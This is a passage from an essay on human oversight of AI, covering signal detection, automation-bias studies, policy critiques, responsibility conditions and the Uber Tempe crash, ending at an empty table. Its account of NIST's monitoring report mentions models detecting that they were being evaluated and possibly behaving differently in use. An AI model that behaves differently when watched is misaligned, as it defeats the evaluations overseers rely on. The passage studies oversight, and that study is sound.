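The function *z* takes a rate and gives the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the average. For example, *z* of 50% is 0, *z* of 80% is about 0.84 and *z* of 10% is about −1.28. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, and a higher value means the reviewer is better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. The criterion, *c*, is the point at which the reviewer objects, measured from midway between the averages. A positive value means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before objecting, and a negative value means a little is enough.

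Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The reviewer catches 80 harmful outputs and misses 20, but also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the 1,070 alarms are correct. Sensitivity is about 2.12 and the criterion about 0.22.

Few people would enjoy being wrong 93% of the time they speak up. If the reviewer gets tired of it and becomes more reluctant, so that the false-alarm rate drops to 2%, the hit rate has to fall too, because the reviewer is no better at telling the outputs apart. With *d′* still at 2.12, it falls to about 53%, and 47 harmful outputs get through. A more suspicious reviewer with the same sensitivity would miss fewer and raise far more false alarms:

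| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Harms missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 10 | 1,980 | 4% | −0.22 |
| 10% | 80% | 20 | 990 | 7% | 0.22 |
| 2% | 53% | 47 | 198 | 21% | 0.99 |

A manager who looked only at accuracy would choose the wrong reviewer. The reviewer who misses 47 harms judges nearly 98% of the outputs correctly, while the one who misses 20 judges 90% correctly. A reviewer who never objected to anything would judge 99% correctly.

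As an AI system becomes safer, a larger share of its overseer's alarms are false. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs were harmful, the original reviewer would catch eight of them and raise 999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be right, and it would take some discipline to keep investigating them.

### Who should set the threshold

Where to put the threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10% catches 27 more harmful outputs but adds 792 false alarms, or about 29 for each extra harmful output caught. Raising it further to 20% adds about 99 for each. If a false alarm takes a radiologist two minutes and a miss can mean permanent brain damage, 29 seems easily justified and 99 is probably still justified. Neither would be justified for a tool that sorts holiday photographs.

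*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (2025) applies this reasoning to software that recognises pills. A false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could send the wrong medicine to a patient, so it makes sense for the software to raise alarms readily.

Somebody with authority should make this choice openly, because otherwise the reviewer will make it by default, perhaps while tired and rushed. Software design can also shift the threshold unintentionally. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. People who received an AI recommendation required less evidence before saying yes than people working without AI, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Those who got help exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, kept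 about the same threshold as people working unaided. This word task is very different from radiology, but a hospital that tracked only accuracy would not notice a shift like this.

Moving the threshold only trades missed harms for false alarms, or the reverse. To catch 80% of the harms with a false-alarm rate of 2%, the reviewer would need a sensitivity of about 2.9. Telling people to be more careful is unlikely to achieve that. Better information is more likely to, such as earlier scans of the same patient or a confidence score that matches how often the system is right.

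The hospital also has to measure its reviewers' hit rate. It can count their alarms and check how many were right, but its ordinary records won't contain the harms that everybody missed. Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast two ways of testing oversight. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained, which is cheap but gives no evidence about *H*. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record which faulty outputs they catch. The hospital could do this with old scans whose diagnosis is known, including some that the tool got wrong. Such tests are expensive, and the results may not apply to another department, so they suggest combining the methods, for instance by running tests where a checklist is inconclusive. For a tool whose errors can leave someone brain-damaged, it seems reasonable to insist on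 at least one empirical test.

### Three layers of oversight

Signal detection theory can describe a person judging one output or a committee judging a month's worth of outputs. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, which differ in what people look at and what they can do about it.

In the real-time layer, radiologists weigh the tool's output on each scan against the image and the patient's history. In the systemic layer, senior radiologists, safety teams and the system's designers look at totals, such as how often the tool raises a flag and how often radiologists overrule it. They can restrict the tool to certain patients or suspend it. The compliance layer consists of compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies, and its signals include negligence claims.

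The layers depend on each other for information. A radiologist who overrides a wrong score and tells nobody has protected her patient, but the override will be missing from the safety officer's chart. This is the main reason to specify whom the overseer tells. A failure in the real-time layer can also spread to other layers. If radiologists miss the same bleeds that the tool misses, the tool will appear to work very well in the monthly figures.

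One remedy is for a second reader to recheck some scans whether or not anyone has complained. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg noted that people can monitor every output or only selected samples, and can do so always or only when an affected person asks. But random sampling is a poor way to find rare harms. Suppose the tool leaves 9,000 scans unflagged in a year, and 20 of them show bleeds. A second reader who rechecks 500 at random will find about one. Following up patients who return with worse symptoms would probably find more bleeds with less work, but only after the harm is done.

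### Harms that no single case reveals

Even a radiologist who read every scan perfectly would miss harms that consist of a pattern across many scans. Gaube and colleagues give systematic bias against particular groups of patients as an example of a risk not visible in individual cases. Every tool misses some faint bleeds, so one miss in an elderly woman is no evidence that the tool does worse with elderly women.

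Totals can also hide the bias. Suppose the tool catches 92% of bleeds in nine-tenths of the patients and 72% in the remaining tenth. Its overall rate is 90%, which might be what the vendor promised. To see the problem, someone in the systemic layer must break the figures down by group, and the records must show who belongs to which group. Even then, a hospital with 100 bleeds a year would have about ten in the smaller group and would see roughly three misses where it expected one, a difference that could easily be chance. The vendor or a regulator, with figures from many hospitals, could be much more confident that the difference was real.

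They would also have to decide what counts as bias. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that detecting unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness, and the standards conflict. Suppose the tool catches 80% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. It treats the groups equally by those two measures. But if 100 patients in one group have bleeds and only 50 in the other, 47% of flags are correct in the first group and 30% in the second, so flagged patients in the second group are more likely to undergo needless further tests. When bleeds are more common in one group than the other, an imperfect tool generally cannot equalise all these rates. A monitor that checks only one of them may therefore miss what another person would call discrimination, so the hospital should record which standard it has chosen.

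Slow drift is hard to see because each radiologist comes across so few of the tool's misses. Suppose the tool used to catch 90% of bleeds and now catches 80%. If 20 radiologists share the hospital's 100 bleeds a year, each used to come across one miss every two years and now comes across one a year. No radiologist could be expected to notice that. A much faster decline can escape notice too. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 48 doctors and final-year medical students used an AI system that got steadily worse. Only six reported the decline without prompting.

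The safety officer has a better chance of noticing that the tool got worse, but not a very good one. A month brings about eight bleeds. Under the invented rule of investigating after two misses in a month, the officer would investigate in about 19% of months when the tool had not changed, and in only about half of months after it got worse. Waiting for a full year's figures and investigating at 15 misses would give a false-alarm rate of about 7% and a hit rate of about 92%, but patients would have relied on the worse tool for that year.

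If the vendor pooled figures from twelve similar hospitals, it would collect as much evidence in a month as one hospital does in a year. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions at scale, using software that tracks changes in how common a condition is and in the mix of patients. Pooling works best when a malfunction has the same cause at every hospital, such as a bad software update. If the cause is one hospital's new scanner, data from the other eleven will dilute the evidence, so the hospital still needs its own review.

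The hardest harms to detect are those to people whose cases the system never handles. Suppose the CT tool raises many false alarms and radiologists read the flagged head scans first. A man with a ruptured spleen waits an extra hour for someone to read his abdominal scan. The tool never processed his scan, so the harm from the delay will not appear in its error rates, however the safety officer breaks them down. An emergency doctor might notice the delay. The hospital's safety team could also notice it if it tracked waiting times for every scan in the department, including those the tool does not process.

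People outside the organisation sometimes find harms that its own monitoring misses. At the seminar that produced Gaube and colleagues' framework, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University argued that formal audits often miss some harms, particularly those affecting marginalised communities. She described users who investigate and document failures together, and WeAudit, a platform she helped build to support them. This approach is promising for systems that the public can see and experiment with. The man with the ruptured spleen could not take part because he does not know the tool exists. To detect harms like his, the hospital would have to tell the rest of its staff what the tool does and give them a way to report problems with it.

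### What official guidance offers so far

A hospital looking for ready-made thresholds and schedules will not find many. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The report concludes that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring AI systems after release are still at an early stage. Its open questions include who should monitor, what, when and how, and practitioners repeatedly asked the researchers for more guidance.

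The report explains why testing before release is not enough. Such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, AI systems can respond differently to the same input, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. The report focuses on generative AI, so not all of this applies to a tool that scores scans.

A hospital can use the report's six categories of monitoring to check what it has forgotten. They cover whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how well it serves its users, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects on people. Tracking only accuracy would cover just part of the first category. The last category comes closest to covering the case of the man with the ruptured spleen. But the report deals only with measuring an AI system and the components immediately around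 it, and it lists the lack of metrics for benefits to people as an unsolved problem, so his delay could fall outside the monitoring altogether.

Rao and colleagues also found that a lack of shared information about data, model components and incidents hampers every kind of monitoring. This matters most for drift and group bias, which a single hospital may have too few cases to detect. The hospital could make its purchase conditional on the vendor pooling error figures from all its customers, broken down by scanner and patient group, and alerting all of them when one reports a serious miss.

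## How well human overseers detect harm

A hospital can specify a signal, a threshold and a schedule, and its radiologists may still let most of an AI tool's errors through. For decades, researchers have studied how well people supervise machines, first in settings such as aviation and nuclear power and more recently with AI systems. Many laws rely on one person reviewing each output before it takes effect, and most of the research on this arrangement is discouraging. The exceptions suggest what an organisation would have to provide for such review to work.

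### Three kinds of oversight rule

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and sorted them by how much they demand of people.

| What the rule demands | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | The EU's data protection law restricts such decisions when they seriously affect someone | Approving every output satisfies the rule |
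| Human discretion | 14 | In Canada, a human must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often override the wrong outputs |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State requires meaningful review of high-impact decisions that use facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful" precisely |

An agency can easily get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The restriction also doesn't cover many of the most controversial tools, such as those used by courts and child-welfare offices, because a human already makes the final decision. Twelve of these laws let people request human review after an automated decision, but someone already harmed has to know about this right and have the means to use it.

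Green presents evidence that reviewers who can override an AI system use that power badly, both when they accept its output and when they reject it. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system believed them about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges frequently overrode risk scores, often to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release. In several studies, they were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

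The documents that call for "meaningful" oversight imply that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information. The judges could already do the first. On weighing other information, Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

Green found his documents by searching recent legislation, academic papers and news stories, so the counts describe only his collection, not laws worldwide. Ten of the 41 documents concern American risk-scoring tools that were already controversial. He also uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output. His evidence therefore counts against relying on a radiologist who reads one scan, but has much less bearing on a safety officer who reviews monthly figures.

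Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, in sentencing. The court knew of concerns about the tool's errors and biases, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It then upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and needs to be accurate if it does. Austria's employment service likewise praised the precision of an algorithm that assessed job seekers, but called it only a "second opinion" when people criticised it.

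In these cases, officials used human review to defend their tools, and they can also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. But the cases do not establish that any court or agency would have given up its tool without a reviewer to point to, so nobody knows how much human review helps keep such tools in use.

### Institutional oversight

Green proposes institutional oversight, a two-stage process in which an agency must justify a tool, and any human review of it, before adopting either. He does not want governments to remove human reviewers and let the algorithms run alone.

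In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the tool is appropriate at all. Green rules out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the tool becomes. For the rest, the agency asks how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if someone has tested it rigorously for this task and outsiders can inspect it. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. If neither is true, humans should decide alone. If only one is true, humans should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

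If the plan includes human oversight, the report must also contain evidence that people can do it. Green suggests testing the oversight in a laboratory, first with members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will do the job. The agency should also plan to monitor its reviewers after it adopts the tool, for instance by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group.

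The second stage is public approval. A city department could take its report to the city council, as departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to do for surveillance technology since 2018. A state or federal agency could publish its report, invite comments and respond to them. The agency may not use the tool until the review ends in approval.

Green's proposal would not fully replace a named overseer, because someone still has to watch the tool once it is running, and Green's own monitoring plan depends on that. But an agency would have to show that the person it appoints will catch errors, rather than assume it. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, similarly argues for using human monitors only where someone has proven that they prevent harm in that particular case. Green's proposal would be slow and fairly expensive, and public approval does not guarantee that a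 tool is good. But the requirement to test reviewers seems hard to object to when the stakes are high, given the results of the experiments since 2022.

### Experiments with teachers and doctors

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark and asked them to revise the mark. The teachers were shown everything they needed to see the mistake. The researchers randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, and whether the teacher believed that a person or an AI system had given it. Silicon Canals, which reports a sample of 1,339 serving teachers, describes a harsh version in which work worth eight points was given five.

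Teachers revised marks that were labelled as set by either an AI or a colleague. When the original mark was too harsh, their revised marks were 22% further from the objectively correct mark under the AI label than under the colleague label. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

The researchers attribute more than half of the effect to teachers crediting a harsh algorithm with more ability and responsibility. That explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result, because they randomised the labels, not the teachers' beliefs about the algorithm. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* adds that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Schools might well choose such teachers to oversee their marking software.

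The trial measures the effect of a label on one kind of error. It doesn't measure the share of AI errors that teachers catch in an ordinary week, and presumably it didn't affect any pupil's real grade.

Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which doctors did poorly on a different task. An AI system had wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those less sensitive. The doctors could see from the results that the classification made no difference to recovery, but they still judged the treatment only moderately effective for the patients labelled less sensitive. They made the same mistake in a second experiment, in which patients recovered just as often without the treatment. They were apparently no better at spotting the error than the lay people the researchers had tested earlier. This supports Green's suggestion that tests on the public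 can give an early warning about professionals, at least for tasks like this one.

In radiology, the problem was partly that people gave the AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied the information that professional radiologists could see (earlier accounts of the study give a sample of 227). Adding the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but adding contextual information that the AI did not have did.

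The researchers found that the radiologists made two mistakes when combining the evidence. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading when the two overlapped. Suppose one scan in ten shows a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A suspicious patch that multiplies the odds by four raises the probability of disease to about 31%. If the AI flags the scan for a separate reason of equal strength, the odds multiply by four again and the probability reaches 64%. But if the AI flags it because of the same patch, a radiologist who treats the flag as independent evidence will estimate 64% when the probability is still about 31%.

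### Recruiters and lenders who knew the AI was biased

Those experiments tested whether people notice an error. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and other researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied what people do when someone has already told them about the problem. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times.

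The applicants were 528 real people who had done a task beforehand. "Job" applicants had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. "Loan" applicants had received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to pay back. The researchers trained AI models to predict these results. A fair version ignored gender and nationality, while a generic version used both, strongly favouring men and somewhat favouring Germans. One group of professionals worked alone, a second got advice from the fair AI, and a third got advice from the generic AI. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

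The warning made no difference to how often people followed the advice. In a conference summary, Gaudeul and colleagues put the rate at 55% for both AIs, not much above the 50% expected from choosing between two applicants at random. The advice still affected whom people chose. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic one, which also pushed choices against Italians. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

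The researchers read this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, because people would mostly have earned more by following either AI every time. But the way participants were paid also limits what we can learn about oversight from the experiment. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the generic hiring model was right more often than the fair one (91% against 85%). So the experiment rewarded people for going along with discrimination, as real employers may also do. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

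The evidence on language models is thinner. A study called *No Thoughts Just AI* had 528 people screen CVs with recommendations from a racially biased language model. According to OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, a commercial summary, participants reproduced the model's bias almost perfectly. If so, they were far more compliant than the Italian and German professionals, but such a summary is weak evidence for so strong a claim. Overseeing an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, is harder than judging a single recommendation about two applicants, because the overseer must also work out which of the agent's many actions deserve attention.

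### When the AI is better than its overseer

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that when an AI is more accurate than a person, its advice improves the person's decisions, but the pair still does worse than the AI alone. This pattern has been found in medicine, baggage screening and face matching. In one study of lung cancer, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and the AI about 80%. The article draws on *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, and on 2025 work by Rieger and colleagues on highly reliable systems.

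This result doesn't mean that overseers fail to catch errors. They can catch most of them and still lower overall accuracy by changing outputs that were right. Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

A reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong outputs and introduces errors into 4% of right ones can lower or raise the total number of errors, depending on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI gets 20% of 1,000 outputs wrong, the reviewer corrects 120 errors and adds 32, so the total falls from 200 to 112. If the AI gets only 5% wrong, the same reviewer corrects 30 and adds 38, so the total rises from 50 to 58.

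The reviewer may still be worth keeping in the 5% case if the 30 corrections are missed bleeds and the 38 new errors are only unnecessary second looks. Studies that report only combined accuracy can't show whether a reviewer is worth keeping, and people who cite them as proof that oversight doesn't work overstate the evidence.

In-Mind attributes the pattern mainly to people's need to feel useful, since simply approving the AI's output seems wrong to someone who is legally responsible for the decision. It also says people trust humans more than machines. The Greek teachers did the opposite when the mark was harsh, and the London police trusted their system far too much. So there doesn't seem to be a general tendency to trust AI too much or too little, but in most of these studies people were poor at telling when to trust it.

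### Where overseers have caught errors

The best-known evidence in favour of human oversight comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, staff decide whether to investigate, with the help of a score that predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied how staff used the tool and, according to Green, found that staff were able to override many of its errors. Green gives this finding half a sentence before returning to the evidence against oversight. It deserves more attention because, unlike most of the laboratory studies, it involved experienced people doing their actual jobs and making decisions that affected families' lives.

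Several things may explain the call screeners' success. They have the caller's account of what happened, which can contradict a score. The county gave supervisors full discretion and trained its operators. It also asked for written reasons and a supervisor's approval when staff overrode the tool, which could discourage hasty overrides but also justified ones. The finding is better evidence that oversight can work than of how reliably it works, because staff can override many errors while missing others and rejecting some good scores.

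Other evidence points the same way. In a systematic review of automation bias, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt note that most research on medical decision-support systems shows better performance overall, although the systems also introduce new errors. Researchers who are mostly critical of oversight acknowledge in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* that human operators have successfully taken over from autonomous cars in danger and that many users easily spotted ChatGPT's factual errors. The Greek teachers corrected an AI's lenient marks about as well as they corrected a colleague's.

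### What separates success from failure

Independent information is probably the most important factor. The Allegheny screeners plausibly had it, and contextual information helped the radiologists. A reviewer who has only the AI's inputs must outperform it on the same evidence, which is strange to expect when the organisation bought the AI because it was better than its staff. But information isn't sufficient. The teachers had the correct answer in front of them, and the doctors could see how their patients had fared.

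Green cites studies in which people worked better with an algorithm when they made a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. For the CT tool, the radiologist would record a first impression before seeing the score. This would take extra time, and it would be harder to arrange when the tool has already sorted the queue.

The effect of review time is less well studied, because these experiments mostly varied labels, information and the AI's reliability. Gaube and colleagues list time pressure as a risk in radiology and hiring, and a reviewer with ten seconds very likely does worse than one with five minutes. But how much each extra minute improves accuracy is unknown, so a hospital would have to measure this for its own radiologists.

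Training can reduce automation bias but cannot eliminate it, according to Green. General education is no substitute, judging by the teachers with postgraduate degrees. The researchers behind that trial think it is not enough to tell teachers that AI can make mistakes, so they are developing a course that shows teachers how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong. Overseers may also lose skills through lack of practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that they keep their competence by doing the work that AI now does for them. It does not measure this effect, but Green cites older research on automation that found skills deteriorating. A hospital could respond by having radiologists read some scans without the tool.

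An AI system that is often wrong gives its overseer more errors to correct and more reason to stay alert, but it is also a worse system. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, had 36 people look for financial fraud with a system described as 100% reliable, 90% reliable, 80% reliable or of undisclosed reliability. Only the people who thought it was 100% reliable followed it systematically. The study was small, with about nine people in each group, but it suggests that a vendor's claim of perfection could lead reviewers to stop using their own judgement almost completely.

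Incentives may matter as much as any of these. An employer that pays people for speed, or for results that the AI predicts well, cannot expect them to protect applicants from the AI's biases. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's experiment, calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system in which organisations set guidelines, monitor outcomes and give decision-makers data on their performance. This is close to Green's position, and the performance data would address the interviewees' complaint that nobody told them whether their decisions had been right.

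### Explanations and confidence scores

Designers often have the AI explain itself to help overseers, but explanations have a poor record. Green cites studies in which they did not help people make better use of algorithmic predictions, and others in which they increased trust in wrong recommendations, in one case even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Making a model more transparent has also reduced people's ability to detect its errors. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how much gender and nationality counted in each grade, but they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

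One likely reason is that these explanations describe why the AI reached its answer, while the overseer needs to know whether the answer is wrong. A heatmap over a bright patch on a scan shows that the tool focused there, but not whether the patch is blood or calcium. In-Mind suggests that systems should instead indicate which kinds of cases they handle well and which they handle badly. That seems more useful, though the proposal is untested.

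Confidence scores address the right question more directly, but only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues list poorly calibrated confidence as one way oversight of a CT tool can fail. A tool that had not been trained on images from the hospital's new scanner might be confident but wrong, and its score would then make the radiologist less likely to catch the error. People also struggle to use percentages, so In-Mind suggests labels such as low, medium and high.

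A well-calibrated score might be most useful for deciding who handles which scan. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence can be corrected, cases should go to either a human or the AI, and rarely to a human assisted by AI. The hospital could let the tool clear the scans for which its scores are most certain and give radiologists more time for the rest. But then nobody would read the cleared scans, and the tool's errors on those scans would reach patients unless someone rechecked a sample or followed up with those patients.

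## What a named overseer needs in order to answer fairly

People harmed by an error may blame the overseer who missed it, sometimes rightly. Whether the blame is fair depends on what the overseer could see and do at the time, and the employer usually decided much of that long before the error.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They identify four conditions a person needs in order to do that reliably.

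*Causal power* is the ability to change the system or its effects in a relevant way. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone overseeing a tool that scores university applications may only need the power to disregard a score and report problems to the provider. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and neither does an override that the organisation ignores by default.

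*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation. The overseer must know that a risk is present and know of something that would reduce it, but can be unsure about much else.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Someone who is drunk or badly short of sleep may lack it. An overseer can also lose it because of the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.

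*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist overseeing university admissions could meet the other three conditions and still overwrite the high scores of applicants of colour. A more ordinary problem is a conflict of roles, as when an HR manager must both pick the strongest candidates and keep the process fair.

The organisation largely controls the first three conditions, because it installs the stop button, chooses what appears on the screen and sets the workload. The overseer's intentions are their own, although pay and targets can distort them.

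### Effective by luck, or responsible and useless

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. They summarize this as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If this is right, an employer cannot claim both that its oversight was effective and that the overseer could not have prevented the harm. An employer that blames the overseer must also show that it gave her the means to do the job.

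An overseer who rejects one output in ten at random will stop some harmful outputs, but she rejects harmless ones at the same rate, so her sensitivity (the *d′* of signal detection theory) is zero. She lacks epistemic access, and Sterz and colleagues would not call her effective. That seems correct, because a hospital can't rely on her to stop any particular harm.

The slogan's implications are less clear for a careful person who fails. Suppose a radiologist has plenty of time, a clear view of each scan and good motives, but still misses half the bleeds that the tool missed. If we say she lacked sufficient knowledge, we can't tell whether someone meets that condition without measuring their performance. If we say she met all four conditions, she counts as effective by definition, even though she missed half of those bleeds. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because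 different systems demand different amounts of knowledge, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. That is reasonable, but it means the four conditions can't replace a test of how many errors the overseer catches.

The definition of responsibility also leaves out the person's role. A visiting doctor who glances at a screen and sees an obvious bleed that the tool missed could meet the first three conditions. She ought to tell someone, but noticing the bleed doesn't give her the radiologist's duties.

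### A reviewer, a radiologist and a manager

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender whose AI agent reads repayment histories and proposes an action for each account, such as freezing it or sending it to debt collection. A human reviews about 300 proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks.

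The reviewer can reject a proposal, so she has causal power, at least if her employer doesn't punish her for slowing things down. In 96 seconds she could notice that the agent proposes freezing the account of someone who has never missed a payment. If she approves the freeze without looking, she deserves some blame.

But the agent also guesses each borrower's sex, and it treats women more harshly than men with the same risk of default. In a synthetic log that Darapaneni and colleagues built to illustrate this, the agent proposed adverse action on 36.9% of the accounts it took to be women's and 31.2% of those it took to be men's. If the reviewer's 300 cases split evenly, she would see about 55 adverse proposals for women and 47 for men. The lender's records have no field for sex, and the agent's guess appears only in the trace of its reasoning. An auditor with the whole log could find the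 pattern, but the reviewer had no practical way to see it, so she can't fairly answer for it.

The radiologist in the imaginary hospital might instead have as long as she needs with each scan, and a manager who backs her when she overrides the tool. She could then see the blood herself, compare earlier scans and write her own report. If she missed an obvious bleed, the tool's low score would be a poor excuse. She would still be responsible only for the scans she reads, and a slow decline in the tool's accuracy would remain the safety officer's job.

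Time and authority would not be enough to oversee every tool. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Harvard JOLT Digest) describes software that finds tumours from patterns of pixels that no human can see. If a hospital asks a doctor to verify the software's findings by eye, she cannot do it.

The third person is a manager who can suspend the CT tool with one email but never sees its results. She has causal power and self-control but lacks knowledge, so she isn't an effective overseer. She also isn't morally responsible for the missed bleeds under Sterz and colleagues' definition, which is hard to accept because she could have asked for the figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the knowledge condition also covers what a person was able to know. She is responsible under that version even though she isn't an effective overseer, so the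 slogan needs amending.

Sterz and colleagues could reply that she is responsible for her earlier decision not to look, which she made knowing that such tools can fail. Either way, an organisation should not be able to protect its managers by keeping them ignorant. Her position would be different if she had asked for monthly figures and her staff had sent false ones.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the phrase for a human operator who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

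One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full while the reactor lost its coolant. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

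Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane, and one of them pulled the nose up until it stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the reading became valid again and the alarm came back. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots.

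Elish considers a moral crumple zone more than a scapegoat because it can arise without anyone looking for a person to blame. Designers have automation do the routine work and hand control to a human in an emergency, when the human is least prepared. If the automation behaves as its certification requires, the human looks like the only part that failed.

The public does not always blame the operator when a machine fails. It did not blame the operators of the Therac-25, and Elish suggests two reasons. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The operators also could learn of a malfunction only from their patients' reports of pain.

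Elish is studying how people assign blame, so the concept of a moral crumple zone doesn't settle how much blame an operator deserves. Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough time and information to recover from the stall. To decide whether someone is a moral crumple zone, we need to judge separately how much control they had, and the four conditions are a good way to do that.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

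On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. Uber had added its own experimental driving system to the car, a Volvo. At the wheel was a safety driver whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

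| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
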